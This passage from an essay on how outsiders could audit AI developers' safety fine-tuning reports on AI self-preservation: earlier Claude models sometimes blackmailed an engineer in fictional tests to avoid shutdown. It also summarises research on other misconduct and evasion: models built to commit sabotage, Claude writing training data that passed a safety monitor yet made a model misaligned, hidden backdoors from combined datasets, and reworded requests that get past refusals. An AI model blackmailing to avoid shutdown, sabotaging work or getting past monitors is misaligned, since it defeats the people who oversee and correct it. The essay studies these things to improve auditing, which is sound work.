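Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". This seems especially true of post-training, where one model may descend from dozens of checkpoints with unhelpful names. An engineer can often say in a minute which of two checkpoints went into the product and why the other was dropped.

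Interviews can also reveal runs that are missing from the record. An assessor might ask two engineers to draw the model's family tree independently, then compare both drawings with the logged hashes. If one engineer draws a merge that appears nowhere else, the assessor can ask for the files from that merge.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what it learned from such conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and a formal confirmation is better evidence than a casual remark. But an employee's account of a run whose logs no longer exist might never be published, because nobody could establish it any other way.

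Employees can instead go to a regulator, for example through the EU AI Office's reporting tool for whistleblowers. How well this deters hidden training depends on how many people know about the training. Suppose each person who knows of an undeclared run has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If ten people know, the chance that someone reports it is 40%, and with a hundred it is over 99%. A secret program to train a large model would need many people, but one engineer could fine-tune a finished model in an afternoon. If AI agents start and merge runs on their own, as in the Athanor experiments, perhaps nobody will know about those runs.

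Whistleblowers can't report accidental errors that nobody has noticed, such as a grader that reads the chain of thought by mistake, so they are no substitute for reading samples of the records.

### Independence and staffing

People who share an office with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. Chiodo expects auditors to make friends at the company, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article. Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence and staffing to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. As evidence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees.

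METR's October review was quite harsh, although Anthropic could have blocked it, so METR doesn't seem to have become timid. According to METR's list of publications, one of its employees spent three weeks in the spring testing how Anthropic monitors its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, with one tester from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. These results suggest that small teams can find real problems and that METR has stayed independent. But the companies chose to let METR in each time, and a company with something to hide could choose a friendlier assessor or none.

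Companies can also influence who does the work. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, though Goodfire deserves credit for refusing. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate.

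An assessor who has seen several companies' records can compare them, and so can better tell whether a missing log is normal or suspicious. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But using the same assessor at several companies makes the field depend heavily on one organisation's staff and judgement.

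Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Six people can't match the hundreds who might work on post-training. They could still follow one safety stage from its prompts to the released weights, if they could choose the stage after the company had finalized its records. But they couldn't examine every specialist, environment and grader, so they would have to accept the company's word for most of the lineage.

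Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. By 15 December, Anthropic plans to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a government paid the assessors and guaranteed their access, a company could not end an audit by withdrawing its invitation.

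## What a developer could show about safety fine-tuning

Suppose a developer claims that it used reinforcement learning to train its new model on dangerous requests, and that this made the model less willing to help with them. An assessor inside the company could check this by reading logs and talking to engineers. To convince anyone else, the developer would need evidence that an independent auditor can test. That evidence has to show that the training took place, that it changed the model's behaviour, and that the change remains in the deployed model.

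The table gives rough costs for a model the size of Mellum 2 and a safety stage of 100 steps with 4,096 rollouts each.

| Evidence | What it supports | Cost | What the developer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments before training | The developer didn't rewrite the plan afterwards | Almost nothing | Hashes at first, then the graders, code and sample prompts |
| Checkpoints before and after | The stage changed behaviour | 48 GB of storage | Both models' answers |
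| Sampled step records | The stage ran as described | About 2.5 TB for a full checkpoint every five steps, plus slower training | Weights, rollouts and rewards for the sampled steps |
| Lineage to release | The released model descends from that stage | Careful bookkeeping | Every later run, merge and teacher model |
| Run without the stage | The effect lasted until release | Up to the cost of all later post-training | The later stages' settings, and a second model's answers |
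| Auditor's tests | The effect extends beyond the developer's own tests | Days or weeks of expert work | The released model's answers, with and without outside filters |

The developers of *Olmo 3* published most of this material, including the data, code, checkpoints and training logs for every stage. A company that keeps its weights secret could show the same things to an auditor on its premises.

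### Commitments before training

Before safety fine-tuning begins, the developer publishes hashes of the starting checkpoint, prompts, graders, code and settings. This prevents the developer from inventing a plan afterward to fit the resulting model.

The developer should also commit to a forecast, for example that the share of harmful answers will fall by at least half. Otherwise it could run many safety tests and report only the best result. If a stage has no effect and the developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show it.

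Developers also often train the same stage more than once. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. A developer could commit to ten runs and reveal only the one that looks best, so the auditor should ask for the full list of commitments and why the developer dropped each of the others.

### Before and after the stage

The simplest test of a training stage's effect is to put the same requests to the checkpoints before and after it, but the result depends on which checkpoint counts as "before". Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested 12 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, a Think checkpoint 8.9%, and Instruct 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct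 fine-tuning started from that Think checkpoint, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* explains, so it accounts for only about six of the 36 percentage points between the base model and Instruct.

A model can also earn high rewards during a safety stage and behave almost the same afterwards. Latif and colleagues used GRPO to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. During training, a hidden instruction told the model to refuse harmful requests. The researchers omitted it from the final tests because users of an open model might not include it. The average reward during training was 0.855, the highest of the three methods they tried, but the share of unsafe responses fell only from 15.4% to 15.2%. Another method had a lower average reward but reduced the share to 9.9%. The methods used different amounts of data and the researchers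 ran each only once, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. But the GRPO result shows that high rewards alone are weak evidence that a stage changed the model.

Small tests can mislead too. When the researchers collected one answer per prompt, two evaluations of the same checkpoints gave conflicting results on whether GRPO had made the model more or less safe, so they based their main results on eight answers to each of 200 prompts. If an auditor collected one answer per prompt, a fall in unsafe answers from 10% to 5% could be chance with 200 prompts but would be clear with 1,000.

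The auditor should test the model on harmless requests too, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful ones. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) mixed examples of refusals and helpful answers into the fine-tuning of a Mistral model. On average, the trained model complied with harmful requests at a rate 51.1 points below the original model's. But its rate of refusing harmless requests that sounded suspicious was 53.4 points higher. A developer that reported only the first number would make the training look much better than it was.

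### Sampled steps and the path to release

Comparing checkpoints can't show which kind of training changed the model, so the auditor also replays some steps and regrades some rollouts. In a stage of 100 steps, the auditor could check a large share of them. These checks are the most intrusive part of the file because they expose the weights and the graders.

The lineage then has to connect the checkpoint after the safety stage to the released weights, through every later training run, merge and distillation. To check the last link, the auditor can compare hashes on the company's servers or, once the technology is ready, use provable inference. A developer can make this easier by putting the safety stage last, much as Microsoft did with MAI-Thinking-1, which leaves little or no later training to disclose.

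### A run without the safety stage

To find out how much of the safety stage's effect remains at release, the developer can return to the checkpoint before that stage and repeat only the later training, all of it with the same data and settings. The auditor then compares the resulting model with the released one. If the safety stage came last, the auditor can compare the released model directly with the earlier checkpoint.

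Some developers make similar comparisons for their own purposes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that if Anthropic suspects a training environment of causing a problem, it runs experiments with and without that environment. Outsiders can do the same with a small open model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reran OLMo 2's reinforcement learning with the original developer's commands, changing only practical details such as file locations.

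The Olmo 3 report indicates the cost for a larger model. Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. At the report's price of $2 per chip-hour, that is at most about $440,000, including the repeated runs of each stage. Repeating the later stages once, with settings already chosen, would cost less. A frontier developer's later stages could cost far more. The developer might do the comparison on a smaller model, but the result might not hold for the large one.

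A dishonest developer could skew the comparison by deliberately making the second model worse, so the auditor would have to sample that run's records too. Runs with different random seeds also produce slightly different models, so a small difference between two single runs is weak evidence. The developer would then have to protect the second model from theft, because it is capable and refuses fewer requests.

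### Tests chosen after the records are sealed

The auditor should choose the final tests only after the developer has sealed the records and finalized the released weights. If the auditor contributed some of the training prompts, markers planted in those prompts could add weak evidence that the developer used them.

Rewording harmful requests is a good way to test whether the training taught more than a reaction to familiar phrases. Latif and colleagues tried 20 ways of rewording or encoding such requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests, but 91.5% after the most effective change. A model's settings can also affect its safety, even when its weights stay the same. Letting the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason before it answered raised its share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%, so an auditor who tested only one mode could not establish how safe the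 other was.

Open-ended investigation can complement fixed questions. In a January 2026 trial by Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditor examined five models. They identified all three that had been set up to commit sabotage and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the sabotage was overt, and a model that only did slightly worse work on certain tasks would be harder to catch.

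Tests also become less reliable with reuse. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that repeatedly training a model against the failures that tests reveal can overfit it to those tests. The auditor would need new tests for each release and should keep some of them secret even after the audit.

### How later training weakens an earlier stage

Later training rewards the model for new tasks, which often don't encourage it to keep refusing dangerous requests. The same weights produce both code and refusals, so an update that improves the model's code can also weaken its refusals. According to research cited in *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), safety training may be especially fragile because much of its effect is on the first few words of an answer. If later training makes the model more likely to start answering immediately, it may not refuse.

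Guo and colleagues measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had safety training. They fine-tuned it on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then code, using 5,000 ordinary examples for each. Its safety score, which combines refusals of harmful requests with truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6 out of 100. A Mistral model's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2. These are averages over five repeats, which varied by about two points, so chance can't explain the drops.

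An accurate record of Llama 2's original safety training would still be true of this model, which had lost about half its safety score.

Developers can limit the damage. Mixing 10% safety examples into each round kept the Llama score at 64.8, and Guo and colleagues' own method kept it at 85.2. Their method steers updates away from the parts of the model that matter most for safety and retrains the model if refusals drop. An auditor should therefore ask both what happened in the safety stage and what the developer did to protect it during later training.

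These models were small and old and had supervised fine-tuning, so the loss in a modern pipeline may be much smaller. Latif and colleagues' tests of Olmo 3 are more realistic. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after each training stage, on SORRY-Bench and on a second set of harmful requests called AILuminate.

| After this stage | Instruct, AILuminate | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench |
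|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| Preference training | 8.9% | 5.3% | 18.2% | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.8% | 3.9% | 15.3% | 7.6% |

Preference training made both models less safe on both tests, and reinforcement learning then restored some of the lost safety in three of the four cases. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers as it had after supervised fine-tuning. On SORRY-Bench, the difference between those two stages was about four answers out of 436, which could be chance. The final models were still much safer than the base model.

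The order of the stages matters too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two models on three harmless tasks in all six orders. Both models ended up less safe, and much of the variation in safety depended on which task came last. So a test right after the safety stage, or even one stage before release, is a poor substitute for testing the released model.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always erode safety. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics or code stayed as safe as before, or became safer, on five sets of harmful requests. They offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model has several ways of responding to a prompt. If way r has probability p(r) before training and success rate g(r), its probability after ideal training is

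p*(r) = p(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting behaviour, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If success has nothing to do with safety, training favours safe and unsafe ways equally and the overall level of safety stays the same.

Suppose instead that a model is equally likely to respond cautiously or bluntly, and that its cautious responses are safe 90% of the time and its blunt ones 60%. Overall, 75% of its responses are safe. If the blunt way always earns the reward, the cautious way earns it half the time, and β is 0.5, training raises the probability of the blunt way to 73%. The share of safe responses then falls to 68%, even though no response was rewarded for being unsafe.

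The theory treats each prompt separately, but in practice training on one prompt also changes the answers to others, as probably happened with Mellum 2's refusals. Cho and colleagues' experiments show that erosion is avoidable, but a developer can't cite them as evidence that none occurred in its own model.

An early safety stage can also have benefits that later tests don't detect. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes an environment in which a model could earn rewards through harmful behaviour. Base models with 7 billion parameters learned to do so, but some safety-trained models of the same size barely did, probably because they seldom tried the harmful behaviour, leaving little for training to reinforce. This protection depended on the environment. Benefits from even earlier training can also persist. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding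 documents about well-behaved AI to the initial training data lowered misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and later post-training reduced this benefit but did not remove it.

It is still uncertain how well safety training survives long reinforcement learning on other tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported promising results from AI agents that designed their own alignment training, but it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning of this sort.

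### Is proof of training proof of safety?

Safety fine-tuning may fail to teach a model what the developer intended, even if its effects last until release. Kutasov and colleagues studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

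However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

A different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the original test as with about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and it did better on a broader audit. The benefits of training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, also carried over to new situations. These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning in an experiment with a smaller model, but that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment was a fairly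 weak test of whether they last.

For the test-like scenarios, Anthropic could have assembled an honest and impressive evidence file. The data would have matched the commitments, the training steps would have replayed, and the results would have shown misbehaviour falling from 22% to 1%. An auditor who chose new dilemmas of the same type would probably have confirmed the improvement. The file would have misled only someone who took it as evidence about behaviour in general.

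A short description of the data can also leave out details that affect the model's behavior. To make the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. "Conversations about ethical dilemmas" would describe both versions accurately, so an auditor would have to read examples of the answers to tell them apart.

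Reading the data also has limits. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. Claude could also practise against it, so the test doesn't show how often such data arises by accident. But it does show that a clean result from a screening program is weak evidence that the data is safe if a developer or an AI agent is trying to get past the program.

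A dataset's effect can also depend on what it is combined with. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmful examples with little effect by themselves could create a hidden backdoor when combined with similar clean examples. Both sets could look harmless when tested separately. An auditor who examines only the safety dataset therefore can't be sure what it teaches in combination with the rest, so the file should cover everything the developer used in the same run.

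Training records are useful even when auditors can test the finished model, because they help auditors decide what to test. An auditor who knew that a company had trained the model on blackmail scenarios could focus on testing situations very different from those in the training data.

Auditors can also use records to catch false statements that tests would miss, such as an exaggerated number of safety training steps. The missing training might not matter for safety, but one false statement gives an auditor reason to check the developer's other statements more closely.

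When a model fails, training records help find the cause. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4's misbehaviour came mainly from a gap in its safety training, which was almost entirely ordinary chats and had no examples of tool use. They could reach this conclusion because they knew what was in the training data and could experiment with different versions of it.

A summary of the dataset may not be enough for this work. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one 5% of the harmful examples in a dataset made a model misbehave up to 60% of the time, while training on a different 5% made it misbehave only 20% of the time. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether researchers can link harmful answers to the examples behind them by comparing how each would change the model's weights. Methods like these need the examples themselves, which in reinforcement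 learning are the rollouts and their rewards. A developer that deletes them after release also loses much of its own ability to find out what went wrong.
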